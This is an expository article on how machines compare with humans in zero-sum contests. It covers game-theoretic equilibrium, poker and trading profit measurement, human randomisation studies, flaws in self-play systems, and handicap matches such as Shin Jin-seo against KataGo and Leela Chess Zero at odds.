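# Humans against machines in zero-sum competition: the evidence from games, poker and trading

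## Zero-sum contests and how performance in them is measured

In a zero-sum contest, the participants' gains and losses add up to zero. In chess one player's win is the other's loss, and in a hand of poker the winner collects the chips that the others put in. Most work is what economists call positive-sum. When a carpenter sells a table, both the carpenter and the customer get something they value more than what they gave up. Software has competed with people in zero-sum contests for decades, first in board games and later in poker, financial markets and programming competitions. The results are evidence about when machines overtake people and what happens to the people afterwards, but they are reported as match scores, ratings or profits, which do not measure the same thing.

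In a zero-sum contest, a person's result depends on how well they perform relative to their opponent. A chess player who plays as well as last year will win fewer games if everyone else has improved, whereas a carpenter who works as well as last year will still make good tables. The finance scholar Harris (2015) makes the same point about speed in *Trading and Electronic Markets*. Electronic traders need to be faster than their competitors to seize an opportunity, to be first in the queue, and to cancel an outdated order before someone trades against it. If every trader's delay halves, the order of arrival stays the same, even though all of them have paid for new equipment.

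Who the opponents are also matters. Harris notes that well-informed traders cannot profit by trading with one another; they need a counterparty who trades for some other reason or who knows less. Less informed traders can protect themselves by staying out, a defence that a chess player in mid-game lacks.

### Which contests add up to zero

Poker is zero-sum before the house takes its fee, so players' winnings average zero. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, studied a year of real-money online play by more than 600,000 accounts. The site took 5% of most pots, up to a cap, which cost the average player 16 big blinds per 100 hands, the usual unit for measuring winnings. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. The fee cut the share of players who finished ahead from 37.5% to 32%. Well over half of the players lost even before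 the fee, so a zero-sum game need not have equal numbers of winners and losers.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and one party's gain is the other's loss. If two parties agree today on a price for wheat to be delivered in March, and wheat then rises by $10, the buyer gains $10 and the seller loses $10. Both also pay brokerage and taxes, which is why *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study for India's securities regulator, describes derivatives trading as "largely a zero-sum activity before transaction costs". This description covers only money. A farmer may still benefit from selling wheat in advance at a small average loss, because the price is certain.

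Owning shares is not zero-sum, because companies earn profits and all their shareholders can gain together. A person who made money in a rising market has not necessarily beaten anyone. Harris treats investing as zero-sum only when returns are measured against the market index. If some investors beat the index, others must fall short of it, and trading costs make the total negative. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes even this, because the argument assumes that the market portfolio never changes. In practice, companies issue and repurchase shares, and index providers add and remove companies. Investors who merely track the index must therefore trade sometimes, and active managers as a group can gain from them. The objection seems sound, but it concerns the size of the total, and active traders still compete with one another.

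In a ranking contest, such as a programming competition, an entrant can move up only if another moves down, so the rankings are zero-sum. The scores are not, since every entrant can solve more problems than last year. When a machine enters, human competitors may drop in the rankings even if their programs are as good as before.

### Four kinds of machine player

The simplest machine player follows fixed rules written by a programmer. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) ran several crude players of this kind against GTO Wizard AI, a strong poker program built by the training company where they work. A player that folded at every opportunity lost about 65 big blinds per 100 hands, and one that bet all its chips every time lost 381. Many trading programs also follow fixed rules, though better ones.

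A search program works out consequences instead. It considers each of its moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. The zero-sum property makes this manageable, because a single number describes a position for both sides: whatever it is worth to one player, it is worth the negative of that to the other. The value of a position is therefore

value(position) = the largest, over all legal moves, of −value(position after the move, for the opponent).

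In a small game such as Connect Four, a program can carry this calculation to the end of every line of play and find the exact value of every move. Such a program is called a solver. The tree of moves in chess is far too large for this, so a chess program stops at some depth and estimates the value of the positions it has reached.

Other systems learn through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. The best-known is AlphaZero, which started with random moves and was given only the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next round of games. The categories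 overlap, since AlphaZero both searches and learns, and GTO Wizard AI combines self-play over hundreds of millions of poker hands with new calculations during play.

General-purpose models, usually language models, are not built for any one game. Provost and colleagues gave such models a written account of each poker hand and no other tools. In March 2026 the best of them, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, had lost 136, about twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. Strong professionals win around 5 per 100 hands, but against other people, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a professional would have done better than GPT-5.3 against GTO Wizard AI.

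### Superhuman play and perfect play

A machine is superhuman at a game if it is reliably better than the best human players under stated conditions. Perfect play is a much stricter standard, which requires choosing a best move in every possible position. Checking for it requires a solver, and Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used solvers to do this for two small games in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four and compared its moves with the solver's. It chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games, with the first usually coming within the first couple of moves. In positions reached by random play, it chose a best move 59% of the time.

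This result may overstate the system's errors, because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one and some of the "mistakes" may only have delayed a win. In the example that Kong and colleagues chart, however, the position swung repeatedly between won, drawn and lost. They also trained their own modest system and did not test it against people, so the experiment does not measure how far the famous chess and Go programs are from perfection. It does show that self-play can produce a strong player that is not a perfect one. Adding the solver's answers to the training raised the Connect Four figure only to 85%, and the system still made at least one mistake in every game. In Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid, the same help led to perfect play in all 60 test games on one board size but in only 34 of 60 on another.

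The gap between superhuman and perfect play matters little in practice to a human opponent, because the machine needs only to make fewer or smaller mistakes than the person does. But a superhuman machine may still have weaknesses that someone could find, even if they don't show up in its record against ordinary opponents. In poker, where good players must randomise, the counterpart of perfect play is an equilibrium strategy, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium.

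### Scores, handicaps and ratings

The most direct measure of performance is the head-to-head score on even terms, which is wins plus half the draws, divided by games played. Exhibition matches between a champion and a machine usually provide only a few games. If two equal players meet for six games without draws, each has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least four, so a 4–2 victory is weak evidence that the winner is stronger. A lopsided score over many games is better evidence. An exhibition can show that a machine is capable of beating a particular person under the agreed conditions, which include the time limits and how much of the machine's earlier play the person had seen.

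Once one side wins every game, the score no longer shows how much stronger that side is, because it cannot rise above 100%. Organisers can measure the gap with a handicap, such as removing one of the stronger side's pieces in chess or giving the weaker side extra stones in Go. They increase the handicap until results are roughly even, and its size at that point indicates the gap in strength.

Ratings extend the head-to-head score to whole populations of players. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the usual system, in which each player carries a number and only differences between numbers matter. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

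E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score, E, of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. With a 400-point advantage, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. After each game the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, 10 for top chess players. A 200-point favourite therefore gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

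The formula also shows how a player can improve and still have a lower expected score. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.50, which stays the same if both improve by 100 points. If one improves by 100 points and the other by 200, the first player's expected score falls to 0.36.

A ladder is a rating list built from continuing play among many entrants, so it rests on far more games than an exhibition and is harder to distort with one bad day. However, ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. If a program has played only other programs, its rating cannot be compared with human ratings. Very large gaps are also hard to estimate, since at 800 points the weaker side is expected to score only one point in a hundred games. Finally, one number per player cannot represent a cycle. If A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with rock, paper and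 scissors, all three can end up with the same rating, and the formula will wrongly predict an even game in each pairing.

### Profit and luck

In poker and trading, the natural measure of performance is profit. It reflects the size of wins as well as their number, and it can include costs, but it is very noisy.

Suppose a poker player has a true edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, about what a strong professional earns, and that results for blocks of 100 hands scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 100. Over n blocks the standard error of the average is 100/√n. A common rule of thumb asks for a result at least two standard errors from zero, so

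5 = 2 × 100/√n, which gives √n = 40 and n = 1,600.

The test requires 1,600 blocks of 100 hands, or 160,000 hands. With that many hands, the player has only a 50% chance of passing, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. After 10,000 hands, which is a lot for a person to play, the better player is behind about three times in ten.

In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, then a leading program, and won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals regard that margin as huge, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. The result would have been more clearly significant with the standard deviation assumed above, which suggests that the swings in the actual match were larger.

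Burch and colleagues describe a method that removes much of the luck from the score. If a hand is worth 2 chips to a player on average before the next card, and 20 after a lucky one arrives, the method subtracts the difference of 18 from that player's score. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so they favour neither side even when the estimates of value are poor, though poor estimates remove less noise. If one player is a program whose strategy is known, the method also corrects for the program's random choices and averages over the other cards it might have held.

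Provost and colleagues find that this cuts the required number of hands by a factor of ten, which would reduce the 160,000 to 16,000. *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same company's test, reports a factor of about thirty, so 5,000 corrected hands are equivalent to 150,000 uncorrected ones. The size of the reduction depends on the quality of the estimates. Either reduction determines whether a test is affordable, because *PokerSkill* puts the cost of 150,000 hands with a leading language model at $10,500 to $45,000.

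Profit records from ordinary play rarely include such corrections. Potter van Loon and colleagues took players with at least 1,000 hands in one half-year, ranked them by winnings before the fee, and tracked them through the next. Weighted by hands played, the top tenth's winnings fell from 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period to 5.1 in the second, and the bottom tenth's losses fell from 36.1 to 5.9. Some skill persisted, and in their simulations it outweighed chance from about 1,500 hands onward. That threshold is much lower than 160,000 because it concerns a mix of strong and weak players, not one player's narrow edge. But most of the gap between the best and worst records disappeared within six months, and more than two-fifths of the ranked players no longer appeared in the data.

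## What game theory says about who wins

Match scores and profits are noisy, but for finite zero-sum games between two players, mathematicians can prove how well a player can do without counting results. These games include chess, Go, Connect Four and two-player poker. The proof limits what any human can achieve against an ideal machine. It does not extend to six-player poker or to a stock market.

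### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the starting point of game theory. Let p be one player's strategy and q the other's, where a strategy may assign probabilities to moves, and let E(p, q) be the first player's average winnings. Then

max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v.

On the left, the first player must announce a strategy, and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent must announce first. In rock-paper-scissors, announcing first is a disadvantage if players must name a single move, because whoever names Rock will lose to Paper. But a player may announce "each move one third of the time", and no reply to that wins more often than it loses. By the theorem, suitable probabilities always remove the disadvantage. The number v is the value of the game, and strategies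 that achieve it for both players form an equilibrium.

A player who uses an equilibrium strategy therefore averages at least v, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game v is zero, and if the rules favour one seat, the players can alternate seats to make it zero overall. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call such a strategy unbeatable for this reason. Even an opponent who had read the machine's entire strategy, or studied a hundred thousand of its hands, could not beat it on average, though they could win a particular session by luck.

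In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so perfect play never requires random moves and is an equilibrium strategy. Poker players need some randomness because predictable betting would reveal their hidden cards.

### A worked example from poker

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) analyses a small poker game that shows where the probabilities come from. Two players each put in 0.5, making a pot of 1. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to receive a winning or a losing hand and knows which it is, but the caller does not. The bettor may bet 1 or check, which means the players compare hands without a bet. After a bet, the caller may call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. A bet is called a bluff if the bettor's hand is losing and a value bet if it is winning.

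Calling risks 1 to win 2, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction b of bets are bluffs, a call is worth

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1,

which is zero when b = 1/3. The bettor should therefore make one bluff for every two value bets, by betting every winning hand and half of the losing ones. If the bettor bluffs more than this, the caller gains by always calling, and if the bettor bluffs less, the caller gains by always folding.

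A bluff wins the pot of 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff is worth

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c,

which is zero when c = 1/2, so the caller should call half the time. With both players at these frequencies, the bettor wins 0.25 per hand after subtracting the initial 0.5. That is the value of the game, and it reflects the advantage of knowing the hand.

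Now suppose that half of the bets are bluffs and the caller always calls. Each bet is equally likely to win 2 or lose 1, for an average gain of 0.5. At equilibrium each bet is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1, so the bettor makes 0.5 less per bet than with equilibrium play. Over all hands, the bettor's average winnings drop from 0.25 to zero. The exploitability of this strategy, measured from the value of the game, is therefore 0.25 per hand.

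The ratio of bluffs to value bets does not depend on how often the bettor holds a winning hand. In one example from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, the bettor has a winning hand only a quarter of the time and should bluff with one losing hand in six. Winning hands make up 1/4 of the total and bluffs 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, which is again one bluff for every two value bets. The ratio does depend on the size of the bet. For a bet of twice the pot, Ganzfried's formulas give two bluffs for every three value bets, and the caller should call only a third of the time.

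### How machines approach equilibrium

Algebra is enough for a game this small. In larger games without hidden information, programs rely on the look-ahead search described earlier, a design that Plaat (2020) traces in the textbook *Learning to Play* to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design. It worked much less well in Go, and in 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all. In the version that Kong and colleagues used for Connect Four and Chomp, the search next examines the move with the highest

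Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the neural network assigns to it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move in this position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and C is a constant. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Ordinary look-ahead fails when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first but conceals the move. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose each reply a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the program could play Rock every time, and an opponent who notices will play Paper and win every round. Brown and Sandholm fix this by letting each player choose among several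 strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops, so that a strategy that favors one move scores badly in the program's own calculation.

Poker programs also need a way to find the right probabilities in the first place. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, and by 2019 every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had used some form of it. The program plays both sides of the game over and over. At each decision point, which in poker means a player's own cards and everything both players can see, it keeps a number called regret for each available action. After each round it updates the regret for action a:

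new regret(a) = old regret(a) + w × [value of choosing a here − value of the current strategy here].

The weight w is the probability that chance and the other player's strategy lead to this decision point. In the next round, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses every action with equal probability.

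In the poker game above, suppose both sides start by choosing at random. Half of the bets are bluffs, so calling is worth 0.5, folding is worth 0, and the caller's half-and-half strategy is worth 0.25. The bettor bets half of all hands, so w is 0.5, and the regrets become +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding. The caller therefore always calls in the second round. The bettor now bets all winning hands and half of the losing ones, which makes calling and folding equally good and leaves the caller's regrets unchanged. Every bluff loses because the caller always calls, so the bettor stops bluffing in the third round. Every call now loses 1, and the regret for folding rises by 0.5 to 0.375. In the fourth round the caller calls with probability 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.375) = 0.25.

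The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if each side's average regret is below a small number ε, neither side can gain more than 2ε by deviating from its average strategy. Their upper limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

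They applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and almost 10^18 possible states. To make the game manageable, they sorted similar hands into ten groups at each stage, which left about 1.6 trillion states. They then ran the method for two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors. In this simplified game, the best possible opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. But they could not compute how much the best opponent would win in the full game, so the figure leaves out any losses caused by grouping the hands.

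Counterfactual regret minimisation is a form of self-play, because the program improves against its own earlier strategies. In the board game Stratego, where each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for a table of regrets. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, instead trained a neural network to shift probability towards decisions that won games against itself. Simple versions of this method tend to cycle, as in switching from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Sokota and colleagues damped the cycles with regularisation, which keeps the strategy from becoming too lopsided. They started with strong regularisation and large changes to the strategy, and reduced both later in training. The training cost a few thousand dollars.

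### Why people find it hard to randomise

A machine can follow these probabilities with a random-number generator. A person has to know the right frequencies and avoid patterns in the order of moves. The frequencies are hard to judge because, as Sokota and colleagues point out, the value of each decision depends on how often the player makes other decisions. For example, whether a player should bluff with one hand depends on how often they bluff with others.

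People who try to produce a random sequence switch too often and make too few long runs, according to earlier research that Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) review in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*. In rock-paper-scissors, if someone who has just played Rock twice is likely to switch, the opponent should play Scissors, which beats Paper and ties with Scissors.

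Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, measured how much such patterns hurt players' results. Volunteers played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple browser-based learning program that predicted each move from both sides' previous two moves. The 298 people who finished and seemed to be paying attention lost, on average, 15 more rounds than they won, or about 5% of all rounds. A random player would, on average, have won as many rounds as they lost. Results varied widely, and a sizeable minority probably finished ahead. Arai and colleagues think people follow a simple rule for a few rounds, such as changing their move after a loss, and then abruptly adopt another. Players tended to recover just after such a change, when the program's predictions were outdated.

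Wong and colleagues' own experiment had more favourable results. Students played 200 rounds against a computer that searched for patterns. The researchers then tested how far a compression program could shorten each student's sequence of moves, since patterns make a sequence easier to compress. During the game, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers. The students did worse before and after the game, when they were simply trying to be random. Telling them they had to be random to win made no difference. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests how competition could help. If one player favours Rock, the other plays more Paper, which pushes the first towards Scissors and breaks up the habit.

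The two experiments are compatible. Sequences of 200 moves are short, and Wong and colleagues excluded 12 of the 111 students in the two relevant groups because of unusual scores. A pattern too weak for the compression test to detect could still make a player lose a few more rounds in every hundred, which is about what Arai and colleagues found. People can apparently play almost randomly under pressure, but a learning program can exploit a small remaining pattern if the contest is long enough.

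### More players and shared gains

The minimax guarantee no longer holds when a third player joins. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If three players each calculate a different one and take their place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, even though none of them has miscalculated. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and the average result is always the same. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) shows that in a very small three-player poker game, different equilibria can give the players different profits.

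Equilibrium also offers less protection with three players. It ensures that no opponent can gain by deviating alone, but one opponent's blunder may still transfer money from the equilibrium player to the third player. Two opponents may also cooperate. Counterfactual regret minimisation is no longer proven to reach equilibrium, and Ganzfried notes that it failed to do so in a simplified three-player poker game. The methods can still work without that guarantee, as when Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

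Games that are not zero-sum have the same problems even with two players. We can turn any two-player game of this kind into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined gain or loss. For example, two companies may both profit from keeping prices high or both lose from a price war, and either outcome may be an equilibrium. So each company needs to predict what its competitor will do, and cannot just rely on a strategy that is safe against everything.

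### Winning little from weak opponents

Even where the guarantee holds, it only protects a player from losing and doesn't ensure that they profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy ties on average with everyone, including someone who always plays Rock. In the poker example, the equilibrium bettor wins 0.25 per hand from an opponent who always calls, the same as from a perfect opponent. A bettor who noticed that the opponent always calls and stopped bluffing would win 0.50.

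Other mistakes do reduce a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium player. For example, a bettor who checks a winning hand gives up 0.5 on average against a caller at equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm argue that even tying with an equilibrium player may be difficult in complex games, so an opponent's ordinary errors are enough to make that opponent lose.

Exploiting a weak opponent also has risks. If the bettor stops bluffing and the caller responds by always folding to a bet, the bettor's winnings fall to zero. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, the methods available in 2019 needed too many observations of an opponent to compete with people at exploiting opponents. Ganzfried advises starting from equilibrium and deviating only once there is enough evidence about the opponent. There may be several equilibria to start from. In his game, if a bettor who may bet up to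 2 mistakenly bets only 1, the caller can call with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and still be at equilibrium. His rule for choosing among these probabilities gives 5/9.

Whether a skilled person or an equilibrium machine is the better player therefore depends on the opponents they expect to face. The person could earn more than the machine from the same weak players, even though they can't beat the machine head to head.

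### Holes in trained systems

Training usually produces only an approximation to equilibrium, which may be poor in places. Kong and colleagues could check this in Connect Four and Chomp because both games have exact solutions. Their Connect Four system made at least one mistake in every test game. The Chomp results were worse and show more clearly where such an approximation fails.

In Chomp, players take turns to pick a square, removing it and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. An AlphaZero-style system played exactly this way in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, the first player still starts from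 a winning position, but the arms are unequal and copying does not work. The system gave away the win on its first move in all 60 test games on each of these boards, so a perfect opponent could have beaten it every time. When a winning move was available, the system found one 61% of the time on the smaller board and 47% on the larger.

Self-play may help preserve such errors, because games between two copies of a system don't reveal a mistake that neither copy knows how to punish. Kong and colleagues looked at positions in the Connect Four games where the player to move should have lost. In 14% of them, that player won because the opposing copy missed the win. Training on such games teaches the network that a lost position is a good one.

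The system trained with the solver's answers played perfectly against itself on the 10×11 board. But when Kong and colleagues tested it on 35 positions reached by random moves, it found a winning move in only 29. In the games against itself, it had never faced another style of play. A system can therefore play perfectly against a familiar opponent and still make errors in unfamiliar positions.

The training runs were small, with 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, and Kong and colleagues caution against generalising beyond these two games. Chomp may also be unusually difficult for a neural network, because removing one square can change which moves win across the whole board.

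### What theory leaves to experiment

A weakness in a program's strategy helps a human player only if they can find it and steer the game towards it. We cannot work out from theory how hard this is. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them as they gained experience. They suggest this was because the training methods did not ensure convergence to equilibrium. Researchers have also used other software to find ways to defeat superhuman Go programs.

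To test a program for weaknesses, organisers have to give people time, information and an incentive to find them. Sokota and colleagues did this when a leading Stratego player faced their program in 20 games over three weeks. They told him that it would not adapt to his play, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He won one game. A short exhibition against an unfamiliar machine would have been much weaker evidence of whether people could exploit it.

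Game theory also doesn't establish whether the real contest matches the game the machine has solved. The two differ somewhat even in poker. The rules Brown and Sandholm used allowed any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but their program considered at most 14 sizes at a time and needed a separate method to respond to the rest. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for problems a computer can simulate quickly and accurately. A stock market is harder to simulate because traders come and go and some profit by being faster than others, an advantage that a model without timing leaves out.

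## Matches in chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3½–2½. The score alone did not settle which side was stronger, since Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier, although the English grandmaster Speelman (2025) writes in *Hand versus chip* that the 1997 match did. Top players also drew several later matches with chess programs. Vladimir Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz over eight games in 2002, and Kasparov drew two shorter matches in 2003. Then the results became one-sided. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, a top-ten player, 5½–½. In 2006 Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz without winning a game. No world champion has played a serious match against a chess program on even terms since.

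Computers took another decade to beat the best Go players. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to make that type of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players thought the operator might have put the stone in the wrong place. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired the program from competition.

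Matches on even terms soon stopped being informative. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a series of very fast games in which a grandmaster scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of the chess program Leela, running on a single consumer graphics card. That score corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points. Programs have become much stronger since, so handicap matches are now the best measure of the gap between humans and programs.

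### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap and won a match 2–1 against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Korea JoongAng Daily valued the two stones at about 18 points of territory. Shin had said before the match that beating a machine in an even game was currently impossible.

The time limits favoured Shin Jin-seo in his Go match against the AI KataGo. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds. He also spent months studying KataGo before the match. The organisers gave him an incentive to prepare by paying a bonus of 50 million won (about $36,000) for each win, plus a luxury car for winning two games.

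In the first game, a computer's estimate of Shin's winning chances briefly exceeded 99%. He then made a serious mistake in the lower right corner and resigned after 245 moves.

KataGo began the second game with an intricate corner sequence that professionals have learned from Go programs, in which one wrong move can badly damage a player's position. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He had promised to avoid fighting, but with time left on his clock he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two at move 102. KataGo kept narrowing his lead for the rest of the game, but Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours.

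In the third game Shin concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and the computer's estimate of his chances never dropped below 95%.

Go programs learn to estimate the chance of winning from games they play against themselves, so their estimates show how likely a strong program, rather than a human, would be to win from a given position. The Korea Times reports that Shin started the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, because his two-stone advantage was worth about 18.5 points. He lost one of the three games he started with this advantage. Of the 18.5 points, he gave back about 14 in the second game and 7 in the third.

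Three games are also too few to show that two stones make an even contest. If Shin's chance of winning each game is p, his chance of winning at least two out of three is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and still 0.22 when p = 0.3, so a player who would lose seven games in ten could win such a match about one time in five. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he was reluctant to discuss the handicap for a rematch.

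The match is stronger evidence against the larger estimates of the gap. Many Go experts had said beforehand that a single win for Shin would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that he might need as many as six stones. A player who needed six stones for an even game would be very unlikely to win two games out of three with only two stones.

The result may understate KataGo's superiority. Shin remarked that the program doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. The stronger player in a handicap game starts from a losing position and needs the opponent to make mistakes, so solid moves may lead only to a narrow defeat. A Go program designed to set problems for people, as some chess programs are, might have done better with the same handicap.

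### Chess engines that start a piece down

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, have adapted it to play at "odds", a handicap in which it starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen. People can play these programs on the website Lichess, and had done so more than a million times by December 2025. Many of the results below come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs. The games are public, so others can check the scores, but his conclusions are estimates by someone involved in the project.

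An engine that starts a knight down would lose to perfect play whatever it did, so choosing the best moves against a perfect opponent does little to help it. The odds programs choose moves that people are likely to answer badly and avoid exchanges that would simplify the position. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to exploiting a predictable opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

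The table shows results against these programs. The time limits give the minutes for the whole game and the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Player | Handicap | Player's time | Player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | won 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | lost 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | won 4½–3½ |
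| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | lost ½–8½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz (a few minutes) | lost 2–14 |
| mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | lost 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s | lost 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | won 20–14 |

Thinking time makes a great difference. Caruana, second in the world rankings, managed one draw in nine games. Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised the Deep Blue team in 1997, was rated more than 300 points lower, yet he won his match. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), they played eight games over three days, and Benjamin had an hour per game while the program moved almost instantly. Kaufman reported in a forum discussion with Uri Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*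 (2025), that Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day the developers let the program search 50% more positions per move, and it outscored Benjamin from then on, though Kaufman acknowledges that this may be a coincidence.

Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected a handicap of a rook instead of a knight to help him more than it did. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 rook games. In a third match, with even less time, Nakamura drew against the program that plays without its queen.

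The event in Jerusalem tested rook odds at classical time limits, which give each player an hour or more. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five, while playing up to 12 opponents at once. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 with the international chess federation, FIDE, well below grandmaster level. The program's results corresponded to a rating of 2321, or 2417 counting only opponents with master titles. It had done much better in blitz, with 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, which corresponds to a rating of 2909.

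On these figures, the extra time was worth almost 600 rating points to the human players. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because 12 of the 17 players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest. The prizes may also have made the players try harder than people do in casual blitz games.

Kaufman estimates from such results that, at classical time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If he is right, a player rated 2800 should score about 76% with the extra knight. Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, wrote in October 2025 that the program would still lose to the best players under these conditions. But he said Kaufman and others on the team expected it to beat them eventually, even without a rook. The program and the best players have yet to play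 such a match.

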